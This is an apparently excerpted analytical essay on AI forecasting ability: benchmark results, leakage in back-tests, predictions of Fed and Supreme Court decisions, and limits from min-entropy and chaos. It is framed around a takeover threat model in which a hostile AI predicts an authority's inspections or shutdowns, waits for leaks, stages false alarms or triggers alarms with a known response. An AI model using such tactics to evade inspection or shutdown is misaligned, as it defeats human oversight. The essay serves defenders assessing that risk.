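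In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p-values between 0.14 and 0.16). On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

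The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026. To compare the 2024 predictions with those of AI systems answering newer questions, it has to extrapolate statistically, and it warns that this becomes less reliable over time. It notes that the intervals for many systems overlap substantially, which is more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

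Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer, disputes the finding. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is very different from the unfamiliar problems that governments and companies bring to forecasters. The company also suspects that AI systems may partly copy market prices. *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

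An AI that copies market prices benefits from the judgments of many people, some of whom may know something useful. It would lose that help when forecasting secret plans, because public markets are unlikely to offer odds on, for example, which data centre an inspection team will visit on Tuesday.

### How small the differences are

The gap between a good forecaster and an excellent one looks small in Brier scores. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench in October 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101.

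Suppose that a forecaster backs one answer to every question with 88.6 percent confidence, and is right 88.6 percent of the time. The average Brier score is:

0.886 × (0.114)² + 0.114 × (0.886)² = 0.101

A second forecaster who is 91.1 percent confident, and right that often, scores 0.081. Over 1,000 questions, the second forecaster backs the right answer 911 times and the first 886 times. The best humans and a model that clearly trailed them are therefore only 25 questions in 1,000 apart. Real forecasters vary their confidence from question to question, but the example gives the right scale. A gap this small also explains why contests with a hundred questions have trouble ranking the leaders.

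A small improvement in an AI's average score can still matter to a defender, because the AI may have become certain about a few days. In the two-site case, an AI that forecasts the 70 percent base rate every day scores 0.21. If it learns to distinguish two equally common kinds of day, one with an 84.5 percent chance of a visit to the first site and the other with a 55.5 percent chance, its score falls to 0.189. It would also score 0.189 if it forecast the base rate on nine days out of ten and knew the site for certain on the tenth.

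The first AI has slightly better odds every day, while the second can wait for a day when it knows exactly where the team will be. The two would rank equally in a contest that reports only average scores, although the second comes much closer to the exact version of the claim.

### Why tests on past events mislead

Live contests are slow because nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. Many researchers therefore use back-tests, in which they ask an AI about past events and try to restrict it to information from before each event. They can score thousands of forecasts in an afternoon this way, but later information often reaches the AI.

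Forecasting tests can suffer from what researchers call leakage, in which the model has access to information from after the event. This information is public, not secret. It may be in the model's training data, which can include news reports of the outcome. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve this. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment that found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores when researchers asked language models to pretend they did not know the answers. Leakage can also happen through web search, since a search engine may give an old date to a page that somebody later updated.

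A small amount of information from after the forecast date can make a system appear to beat human forecasters. In a back-test on past ForecastBench questions, AIA Forecaster scored 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median (lower is better). Its developers acknowledged that 1.65 percent of its search results contained later information. If a forecaster was exactly as good as the superforecasters, but later information revealed the answers to 3 percent of typical questions, its score on those questions would drop to zero and its average would be 0.97 × 0.111, or about 0.108. Leaks on that share of questions could therefore account for the whole lead. Because the system reads many search results for each question, contamination of 1.65 percent of the results could affect a larger share of the questions.

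In another back-test, on 177 Metaculus questions, an AI scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). The researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities with a standard statistical correction, but not the crowd's. Without the correction, the AI scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. An informal attempt to repeat the result on different questions failed.

Live tests are better evidence than back-tests because the AI can't look up outcomes that haven't happened yet. Their weakness is sample size. The developers of AIA Forecaster ran a live test on 64 prediction markets in August 2025 and said it was too small to show a difference in accuracy between their system and the market. More questions would fix that, but adding questions to a contaminated back-test makes the result more precise without removing the bias.

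### Whether there is a ceiling near human skill

The live results raise the possibility that AI forecasting has reached a limit. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue against worrying about superintelligent AI in the near term, predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. Their reason is what they call irreducible error, the part of a forecaster's error that no skill can remove because the events themselves are partly random. Human limitations left machines a lot of room to do better in chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor think good human forecasters of geopolitics are already close to the best that anyone could do.

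Alexander, who quotes this prediction, generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but admits that he has not found a decisive refutation, and he proposes waiting for the evidence. If AI systems reach the level of the best humans and then stop improving, he thinks there may be something special about the human level. If they keep improving, Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, and similar predictions about other skills become less credible. Writing in July 2026, he expected a good indication within one year and a decisive answer within two.

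The evidence since then has not settled the dispute. The prediction rules out only a meaningful lead for AI, so parity is compatible with it, and the summer FutureEval result shows no such lead. The bots' score also barely changed from spring to summer, as expected if they had reached a ceiling. But a single season is too short to detect ordinary progress. *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates that leading models gain about 0.9 points a month on a closely related scale, or less than 4 points over a four-month season. The change from spring to summer is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, so the bots could have kept improving at their usual rate without a detectable change in their score.

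The two sides might also disagree about what counts as a win. Human forecasters now use language models too, and in one experiment with 991 people, help from GPT-4 Turbo raised their accuracy by 24 to 28 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor allow the humans "simple automated tools", but it is unclear whether a language model that does most of the research counts as one. FutureEval covers petrol prices and company filings as well as geopolitics, so an overall win there would not directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

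Irreducible error varies a great deal between subjects. Some of it comes from chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow into large ones. But an authority that always guards its more valuable site is almost perfectly predictable, so an AI might forecast its inspections very well even if nobody can forecast elections better than humans do today.

An AI that never became more accurate than humans would still be a new kind of opponent, because its forecasts are cheap. Alexander asked a system from FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7 percent chance and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A second AI gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. Their agreement suggests that a machine can now produce in minutes the kind of answer people used to hire experts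 for, though it does not prove the forecasts right. De Neufville describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitoring Vatican newsletters for another.

### What the contests leave out

Contest questions specify which possibilities forecasters should consider. For example, "Will the authority inspect the first data centre before March 15?" identifies the institution, the action and the deadline. An AI facing a secret countermeasure would have to think of the possibilities itself, and could miss the one that the defender had chosen. FutureEval's multiple-choice questions come closest to testing this kind of choice, but the organisers still supply the options. The bot team did worst on these in spring, scoring −5.02, but there were only nine such questions, and Metaculus advises against reading much into such small samples.

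Most of the questions are also short-range. Questions in the spring round concerned events that would be settled by May, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers skew towards the shortest periods. Good results on these questions are relevant to predicting an inspection next week, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI could foresee years in advance how a government would respond to a crisis, as it would need to do for long preparation.

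The largest difference between a forecasting contest and the takeover case is that the subjects of contest questions rarely try to fool the forecasters. Some questions involve concealment, such as whether the United States will attack Iran, but a contest averages them with questions about Tesla deliveries, global temperatures and petrol prices. A forecaster can therefore earn a high average score and still do poorly against an opponent who hides its plans well.

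A defender who expects an AI to be watching can plant false evidence, break an old habit, or exploit the rules that make a forecaster successful in ordinary conditions. Metaculus' standard prompt for its bots includes the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", which is sensible advice for a contest in which 67 percent of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no. Egypt exploited the same tendency to favor the status quo with its repeated exercises in 1973.

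A forecaster can even earn an excellent score on rare events without providing any warning. Suppose an authority carries out one surprise raid in 50 weeks, and an AI forecasts a 2 percent chance of a raid every week. Its Brier score is 0.0196, far better than the superforecasters' 0.081 on ForecastBench. But its forecasts don't indicate which week the raid will come. To judge whether the AI could evade the raid, a defender would need to compare its forecast for that week with its forecasts for the other 49.

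Contests also contain few events as strange as an attempted AI takeover, and no one has a base rate for how ministers behave when AI systems are trying to seize power. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1 percent and 2.2 percent. He rejected these numbers because he thought the question was unlike those on which such systems have proved themselves, though he conceded that it looked bad to reject their advice the first time it challenged him.

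In other ways the contests may understate what a hostile AI could do. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in the spring round of FutureEval. In an earlier round, the 15 most successful bot makers spent about $1.40 per question. Some bots lose points through simple errors like misreading units or failing to open a web page. An AI with large amounts of computing power could spend thousands of dollars on forecasting a single decision by the authority, and keep revising its forecast until the inspectors arrived.

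## Testing whether a particular institution can be predicted

Forecasting contests average over hundreds of unrelated events, so they can't show how predictable any one institution is. Better evidence comes from researchers who try to predict the same decision-making body many times. They have done this most thoroughly for the committee that sets US interest rates and for the US Supreme Court, and they report accuracies of up to 94 percent. A reader who wants to know what such a number is worth should ask four questions:

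- How often would the base rate have been right?
- What did market prices, or a crowd of informed people, predict? A system that only matches them may be copying them.
- Did the institution decide after the model's training data ended, so that the model could not have read about the outcome?
- How many decisions did the test cover? With only ten, a single lucky guess adds ten points.

### Interest rates

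The Federal Open Market Committee is the part of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) that sets the target for short-term interest rates. Its twelve voting members have eight scheduled meetings a year, where they decide whether to raise, cut or hold the target.

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) predicts these decisions by simulating the meeting. Hou and colleagues give several roles to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. An "analyst" works out what traders in interest-rate futures expect. An "economist" then proposes three options, typically a lower rate, a middle course and a higher rate. Three more copies play committee members. Hou and colleagues designed these characters by grouping real members, past and present, by traits such as their years on the committee and how much they talked about inflation or jobs.

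The simulated members read economic figures from two days before the meeting. They also read two documents that the Fed publishes: the Beige Book, which describes business conditions in its twelve districts, and the "dot plot", a chart of where each policymaker expects the interest rate to go. The members then debate the options and vote.

The best version of the system was right about 15 of the 16 meetings tested, or 93.75 percent, from February 2023 to December 2024. A system with a true accuracy of only 70 percent would do at least that well about one time in 40. Hou and colleagues also tested two other versions on the same meetings, and each got 14 right, only one fewer than the best version.

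The committee held the rate at nine of the 16 meetings, raised it at four and cut it at three. Someone who always forecast a hold would have been right nine times, or 56 percent. A better rule is to forecast that the committee will move in the same direction as last time, which would have been right 12 times. FedSight got the direction right every time. Hou and colleagues also compare it with a linear regression, but beating that shows very little, because the regression scored 31 percent, worse than always forecasting a hold.

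Market prices are much harder to beat. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) studied bets on Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events. At every meeting since 2022, the committee chose the outcome that Kalshi traders had considered most likely the day before. Interest-rate futures did almost as well. The difference came from the September 2024 meeting, when traders were divided between a cut of a quarter of a point and a cut of half a point, and the committee chose the larger one. FedSight's only miss was probably at the same meeting, because it predicted the right direction but was wrong by a quarter of a point.

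Someone who repeated Kalshi's favourite would therefore have been right 16 times, compared with FedSight's 15. A difference of one meeting is meaningless, especially as FedSight's figures were a day older. More importantly, FedSight's inputs included the futures odds, so its record can't show that simulating the committee adds anything to them. Testing that would require removing the odds and running the simulated meetings again.

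Another problem is that GPT-4o may have learned some of the outcomes in training. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the end of the model's training data, and six of the 16 meetings took place before then. FedSight also got all eight meetings of 2018 right, compared with six for *MiniFed*, an earlier simulation of the committee by Seok, Wen and colleagues (2024), but GPT-4o's training data could have included reports of all eight decisions. Hou and colleagues reply that their simulated members do better than models that rely only on what they learned in training. This is some evidence that the debate helps, though it could also help a model recall an outcome it had partly learned in training.

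The Fed wants people to know roughly what it is going to do, so even a perfect record of predicting its decisions would depend heavily on its own signals. In July 2024 the committee signalled that it would probably cut rates in September, and market forecasts of the rate fell sharply. The following summer, as Diercks and colleagues describe, remarks by two of the Fed's governors raised the odds of a July cut to 25 percent, and a strong jobs report brought them down again. The signals do not always make the decision clear. According to *Prediction Markets Pass the Fed Test*, a market commentary, the odds of a surprise increase under the new chair, Kevin Warsh, reached 40 percent shortly before one decision in 2026.

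### Supreme Court rulings

The Supreme Court is a harder test because it doesn't announce which way it is leaning. But it reverses far more often than it upholds, which gives forecasters a strong base rate. This is because the justices choose most of their own cases and tend to pick ones they think a lower court got wrong.

In 2017 Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published the model that later researchers usually compare with their own. It is a random forest, which combines the answers of many simple decision trees. It uses coded facts about each case, such as the subject and the lower court it came from. To predict each year's decisions, the model learned only from earlier years. Across almost two centuries of decisions, it correctly predicted 70 percent of case outcomes and 72 percent of individual votes.

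Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, reran this model on the term that began in October 2024. It correctly predicted 75 percent of the cases, or 73 percent when he restricted it to facts known by the time of oral argument, the public hearing where the justices question the lawyers. Always predicting a reversal would also have scored 73 percent, so the old model was almost no help in predicting who would win that term.

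Stiglitz built his own system by further training Llama 3.1, Meta's open language model, on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms, using the lower court's decision, the written briefs and each justice's questions at oral argument. The system estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse, and a simulation combines those probabilities into a forecast for the case. He tested it on the 2024 term and compared it with FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which people compete to predict the Court's decisions.

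| Test | System | Always the most common outcome | Market or crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, 16 meetings | FedSight: 15 right | Hold: 9 right | Kalshi: 16 right |
| Supreme Court, 56 cases | Stiglitz: 46 right | Reverse: 41 right | FantasySCOTUS: 42 right out of 55 |

This is the best result in the field, but the system got only five more cases right than a rule that needs no computer. It departed from the rule in nine cases, predicting that the Court would uphold the lower court, and was right in seven. If the system were no better than the rule, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 percent of the time. The human crowd also remained better at predicting individual votes, getting 81 percent right to the system's 74.

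In other respects Stiglitz's test is cleaner than FedSight's. Llama 3.1's training data end in December 2023, before the Court heard any of these cases. Information about the rulings could still have leaked in, because he used other leading language models to extract the features of each case, and a model trained on text about a ruling might have been influenced by it. His system also had to make its prediction at the end of oral argument, often months before the ruling, while the human players could read commentary and wait until just before the decision.

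The system's mistakes matter as much to a defender as its score. The Court unanimously upheld the lower court in six cases, and the system predicted only one. It also missed both cases in which the Court upheld the lower court by five votes to four. Stiglitz thinks the system falls back on the usual result when a case gives only weak signals, so it does worst when the Court rules differently than usual.

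The Court has been more predictable in some years than in others. FantasySCOTUS players collectively got 83 percent of cases right in the 2023 term and 76 percent in the 2024 term, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). In the 2025 term they got almost 95 percent right, according to the Civitas Institute. The same model could therefore score much higher on the 2025 term than on the 2024 term, so its score is only meaningful when compared with the crowd's score on the same cases. Blackman, who founded the league, suggests in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that recent appointments have left fewer votes in doubt.

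General-purpose language models can also forecast the Court without special training. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. Some of the predictions were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' success with individual justices came from distinguishing liberal justices from conservative ones. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

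An AI cannot have memorized a ruling that came after its forecast was published. While *Chatrie v. United States* was pending, a legal commentary in the National Law Review reported the predictions of three commercial legal AI tools. The case concerned a warrant that the police had used to collect cellphone location records. All three tools predicted that the Court would reverse the decision against Chatrie, two of them by 5–4 and one by 7–2. Press reports after the oral argument had suggested that the justices were inclined to allow such warrants. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) records that the Court ruled 6–3 that the government had carried out a search, as Chatrie had argued. The tools' predictions were closer to the outcome than the press reports were, though none of them got the vote right. But this was only one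 case, and always predicting a reversal would have given the same answer.

The justices know that people are trying to predict their decisions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor told law students that a colleague had mentioned a computer system with a very high success rate at predicting the Court, and that she thought it "a very bad thing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns*. Stiglitz points out that courts control much of the data that forecasters need. A court could wait longer to announce which judges will hear a case, leave its opinions unsigned or stop publishing dissents. An institution can therefore make itself harder to predict without changing how it decides. For courts this has a drawback, because people need to be able to foresee the law to follow it.

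### Simulated crises

Crises that governments handle in secret leave too few decisions for a test of this kind, so researchers use war games. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national-security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams facing the same events. The humans and models agreed considerably on the overall response but differed on particular actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, depending on the model and its instructions.

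The models failed most clearly at representing particular people. When they simulated a team's discussion, the players got along implausibly well. Telling a model that every player was a pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did. A predictor with this weakness might foresee that a government will send ships but miss the effect of replacing a cautious minister with a reckless one. The models in the experiment are now old, and newer ones may be much better at playing a character, so the results help identify where to look for errors but don't establish a lasting limit.

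Later studies have mostly had models play against each other. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and in nearly every game at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The models reasoned at length about what their opponent believed and intended. But no human teams played the same games, so the results don't show whether the models would have predicted human leaders correctly. An AI that expected real governments to behave as these models did would probably overestimate how quickly governments escalate.

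### Individual choices

An institution's decision sometimes depends on one person, such as a minister who has to sign an order. The most ambitious attempt to predict individual choices is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They took the same Llama model that Stiglitz used and trained it on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur then predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data, and in almost every experiment it was more accurate than the models psychologists had built for that task. It also predicted choices well when the story around a task changed, for instance when magic carpets replaced spaceships.

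Critics doubt that Centaur works by imitating human thought. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to pick a particular option. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often still gave the answer that had been typical in the original experiment. A hostile AI doesn't need a correct theory of the mind if its predictions are right, but a model that has learned the usual answers to familiar tasks may predict wrongly when the situation changes, with no sign of the error.

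Strategic games are closer to the contest between a defender and a predictor. For a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues collected over 90,000 human decisions in more than 2,400 simple two-player games. Each player's reward depended on both players' choices, as with the authority that has one inspection team and two data centres. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted human play better than the leading theories in behavioural economics. People departed from the best move in regular ways, and they reasoned less well about their opponent in more complicated games.

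These regularities could help an AI predict what an inexperienced official will do under time pressure. But the network predicts how often people in general choose each option. A forecast that 70 percent of players will guard the more valuable site still leaves the AI unsure what a particular person will do, so the result supports the odds version of the claim. The players were also strangers with little at stake and no advisers. A ministry with lawyers, analysts and a week to think would probably make different mistakes.

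### Routine decisions and emergencies

The Fed's interest rate decisions and Supreme Court rulings are among the easiest institutional decisions to predict. Both bodies decide the same kind of question repeatedly, which gives a model past cases to learn from, and each decision has only a few possible outcomes. The Fed puts its decision dates on a public calendar and deliberately gives hints. The Court holds its hearings in public and publishes its reasons. The tests also left out emergency decisions, as Hou and colleagues used only scheduled meetings and Stiglitz excluded the emergency docket, where the Court handles urgent requests.

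A response to a hostile AI would have almost none of these features. A model would have few or no precedents to train on and many more possible answers to choose from. If a government could take any of five actions at any of 20 sites on any of 30 days, it would have 3,000 possible plans, and an AI that ruled out 99 percent of them would still have 30 left. The government would also have a reason to hide its choice, unlike the Fed, which has a reason to reveal its decisions.

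Institutions under pressure often fall back on what they have rehearsed. Armies, fire brigades and power companies hold drills so that nobody has to improvise in a disaster, and Allison's organizational-process model suggests that governments also rely on established routines. An institution could therefore respond to an unprecedented emergency in a familiar way, and an AI that had read its manuals might be able to predict that response without any record of past AI crises.

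As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the Fed cut interest rates without waiting for its next scheduled meeting, by half a point on March 3 and by a full point on Sunday, March 15, which took them close to zero. Much of its response repeated what it had done in the 2008 financial crisis, when it also cut rates to near zero, bought bonds on a huge scale and set up special lending programmes. It even revived some of those programmes under their old names. Someone who had studied 2008 could have predicted most of this in outline. The dates were harder to predict because the cuts came outside the scheduled meetings, although investors already expected rates to fall. The Fed's March 23 announcement that it would buy corporate bonds had no precedent in 2008.

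Rehearsal therefore makes the outline version of the claim more plausible, even for emergencies, but supports the exact version only under narrower conditions. If engineers have practised a single response, such as cutting the power ten minutes after an alarm, an AI that can set off the alarm knows what will happen and when. If they have practised four responses and a minister has to choose one, the AI can learn the four options from the drills, but not which one the minister will choose.

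The AI also has to find out about the drills, and if a small team practised in private, the AI could do so only through a leak. A defender could avoid the risk of drills revealing the plan by not rehearsing, but an improvised shutdown of a data centre is much more likely to go wrong.

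## Where prediction stops, however capable the predictor

The forecasting contests and the tests on courts and committees measured current systems, while the takeover argument is about systems that may be far more capable. Even a system that interpreted public evidence perfectly could fail if the evidence doesn't contain the answer, if details too small to measure decide the outcome, or if the defender reacts to the prediction.

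### Missing information

Suppose the authority could inspect any one of four sites on any one of four days, giving it 16 equally likely plans. An AI reads everything public and rules out 12 of them. If the evidence favours none of the remaining four, the AI's best guess has a one-in-four chance of being right. A more intelligent AI would have the same chance, and could improve on it only by getting more evidence.

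The guessing probability is the chance that the best possible single guess about the plan is right, given all the evidence the predictor has. *A Framework for Non-Asymptotic Quantum Information Theory* (2012) gives the formula:

Guessing probability = Σ P(y) × max P(x | y)

Here y is a body of evidence the AI might see, P(y) is the chance of seeing it, and P(x | y) is the probability of plan x given that evidence. For each possible y, the AI picks the most likely plan. The sum is the AI's average chance of being right.

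Cryptographers usually put this number on a logarithmic scale and call it min-entropy, measured in bits. If the evidence leaves k bits of min-entropy about the plan, then:

Guessing probability = 2^(−k)

If evidence narrows sixteen equally likely plans to four, the AI's uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 2. Each bit removed doubles its best possible chance of guessing the plan, and at zero bits it knows the plan. *An Improved Robust Fuzzy Extractor* (2008), a cryptography paper, states this limit for an adversary with unlimited computing power. König, Renner and Schaffner showed in *The operational meaning of min- and max-entropy* (2008) that the same relation holds when the evidence is a quantum system, so a quantum computer would not get around the limit either.

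A choice among many options can still have low min-entropy. Suppose the authority goes to its usual site half the time and otherwise picks at random from 1,024 others. The AI can name the usual site and be right half the time, so the min-entropy is only 1 bit. The better-known Shannon entropy, which averages over all the outcomes, is 6 bits, and a defender who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the AI has only a 1-in-64 chance of being right.

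Averaging min-entropy over days can mislead a defender in a similar way. *Fuzzy Extractors*, another cryptography paper, gives an example that can be adapted to the inspectors. They have 1,024 equally likely plans, and a road-closure notice gives away the plan on half of all days. The AI faces 10 bits of min-entropy on days when the plan stays hidden and none on the others. The average is 5 bits, which suggests a 1-in-32 chance of guessing the plan, but the AI guesses correctly on just over half of all days. The right method is to average the guessing probabilities and then convert the result to bits.

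Even the correct average may understate the risk. *Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026) distinguishes a guesser's average chance of success from the worst case, which is the chance of success given the evidence that helps the guesser most. The worst case matters more against a hostile AI that can wait for a road-closure notice, because it can then guess correctly every time.

Min-entropy also limits how much a single publication can reveal. *Fuzzy Extractors* proves that evidence with at most 2^λ possible values removes at most λ bits on average. A weekly figure that can take eight values therefore removes at most 3 bits, which multiplies the AI's chance of guessing the plan by no more than eight. This could help an authority decide what to publish, but the limits add up. Ten such figures could remove up to 30 bits, enough to identify one plan among a billion.

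The formula is certain, but the number to put into it usually isn't. Someone who generates a cryptographic key knows how likely each key was, whereas nobody knows the corresponding probabilities for a minister's decision. An authority that believes its 16 plans are equally likely may habitually favor some of them without noticing. The limit also applies only to the evidence the AI has so far. The AI could get more by waiting, or by staging a false alarm and watching how the inspectors respond.

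The AI may not need to identify the whole plan either. If the four remaining plans are for the same site on four different days, the AI already has enough information to avoid that site, even though 2 bits of uncertainty remain about the full plan.

An AI can't work out the exact plan when the evidence leaves several plausible plans that would require different responses. It can still get the odds right. If the evidence supports four plans equally, for example, the AI is correct to give each a 25 percent chance. The claim that an AI can work out the outline of a plan is safer still, because plans that differ in site and day usually share an outline.

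### Pinball

In principle, an AI could have evidence about everything that determines an outcome and still be unable to predict it. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially, so a small measurement error soon ruins the forecast. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, shows how quickly this can happen in a simplified game of pinball.

Three disks sit in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and they are at least L = 5 centimetres apart. Balls bounce between them without losing speed. Two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart.

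1. The disk is curved, so the balls hit it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in angle is at least d/R.
2. A bounce doubles that difference, so the balls leave in directions at least 2d/R apart.
3. They travel at least the distance L before the next disk. By then the gap between them is at least 2L/R × d, which is 5d.

The gap therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An error the size of an atom, 10^(−10) metres, grows to 5^12 × 10^(−10) metres after 12 bounces, or about 2.4 centimetres. This is more than a disk's radius, so if one ball hit the next disk in the centre, the other would miss it. A bounce or two later, the ball could be almost anywhere on the table.

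Better instruments help very little. Improving the measurement from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, a millionfold gain, extends the forecast by fewer than nine bounces. Measuring the position even more precisely would make the velocity less certain, by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. A more intelligent player could not overcome this by understanding the rules of the game better, because they are simple geometry.

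### From neurons to officials

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, because it could not always foresee their responses.

The evidence for chaos is strongest in small parts of the nervous system. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes experiments in which retinal neurons respond regularly to a slowly flashing light. Above 9 flashes per second, the response repeats only every two flashes, and above 12, only every four. Above 15, it becomes chaotic. Single neurons and small networks can also behave regularly or chaotically.

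The evidence is less clear for the brain as a whole. An epileptic seizure is chaotic, and a forecast of the brain's electrical activity during a seizure loses one bit of precision every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic or just noisy. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), another page from the same AI Impacts investigation, concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching it within about a second.

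That does not show that nobody can predict a minister. Two copies of a minister's brain could soon differ in which neurons are firing, yet both ministers could still sign the same order. The statistics of a chaotic system can also stay predictable after its details no longer are. Weather simulations become useless after about ten days, but anyone with historical records can still say that July will probably be warmer than January. An AI could similarly make predictions from a minister's past decisions without simulating neurons.

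Heninger and Johnson accept this for relatively simple chaotic systems but describe two exceptions. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics change unpredictably. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into different patterns depending on how it starts. An official might follow a habit for years and then, in a crisis, act in a way that fits no pattern in the record. It is an open question whether chaos in the brain causes such changes, but they would make the old base rate misleading whatever their cause.

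Groups may be more predictable than individuals. Chaos at one scale need not reach the next if something in between averages it out, as AI Impacts' researchers note about proteins and neurons. A committee could average out its members' unpredictability in the same way. If 11 members vote independently and each has a 70 percent chance of voting yes, the chance of a majority voting yes is 92 percent, so the committee is much easier to predict than any one member. Procedures can also correct small disturbances instead of amplifying them. If an inspector oversleeps, a deputy can carry out the inspection.

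This steadiness disappears when a vote is close, because one person's change of mind can reverse the result. Committee members also influence one another, so a chance remark can move several votes at once. The AI Impacts page has little on whole societies and acknowledges a lack of expertise there. The tests on real institutions are better evidence. The brains of Supreme Court justices are presumably as chaotic as anyone else's, yet Stiglitz's system predicted most of their rulings.

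### Planning around the unpredictable

People may succeed at a task even when they can't predict everything that will happen. Heninger points out that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball with the flippers, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. A commenter on Heninger's post on the forum LessWrong, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, objects that the calculation shows where predicting the ball becomes impossible, but not how skilled a player can become.

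Commenters in another LessWrong discussion, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, apply this to AI. One argues that a capable planner would make plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things. Another compares this to how people forecast the weather but also find ways to handle whatever comes. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario follow this kind of plan when they spread across several sites.

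Chaos may make a system easier to control, since small pushes can have large effects, but the controller has to keep pushing and correct each error before it grows too large. If chaos in a brain amplifies disturbances that begin with its own atoms, the controller would have to make atom-sized corrections inside the skull. An AI would probably find it much easier to influence the official's circumstances, for instance by setting off an alarm to which the rules allow only one response.

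Chaos mostly limits exact predictions, mainly for decisions that are still far off or that depend on one person's state of mind at a particular moment. A predictor can still estimate the odds wherever the statistics are stable.

### Whether intelligence pays less over long horizons

Barak and Edelman think superior intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy, because the real world involves many people who are hard to predict. They expect AI to be far better than humans at work that someone can judge on its own merits, such as designing a bridge or writing software, but to have a much smaller advantage in running a company or a country.

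They think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and humans helped by AI systems with only short-term goals. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They do not expect the AI firm to have an overwhelming advantage. If they are right, a defender with good narrow AI could compete with a hostile AI at strategy, even if no human could do so unaided.

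Barak and Edelman draw part of their evidence from cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, lawyers and judges about 0.9, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, members of parliament about 0.7, and mayors about 0.6. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about 3 standard deviations above average.

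This is weak support for a claim about superintelligence. The AI Impacts page on safety arguments offers another explanation: leaders also need skills such as charisma, so the people who select them may accept a lower test score. The scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 for executives with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for those at the largest firms. If dealing with more people made intelligence less useful, one might expect scores to fall. Differences among Swedish recruits also can't show what a mind far outside the human range could do.

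According to the same page, chaos reduces the benefit of additional intelligence, but humans with narrow AI are still unlikely to compete effectively with a superintelligence. Humans are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. Barak and Edelman's argument suggests a smaller gap in skill than people might expect, but not one close to zero. A reader of their essay added that an AI needs only one elaborate strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to explain why every such strategy fails.

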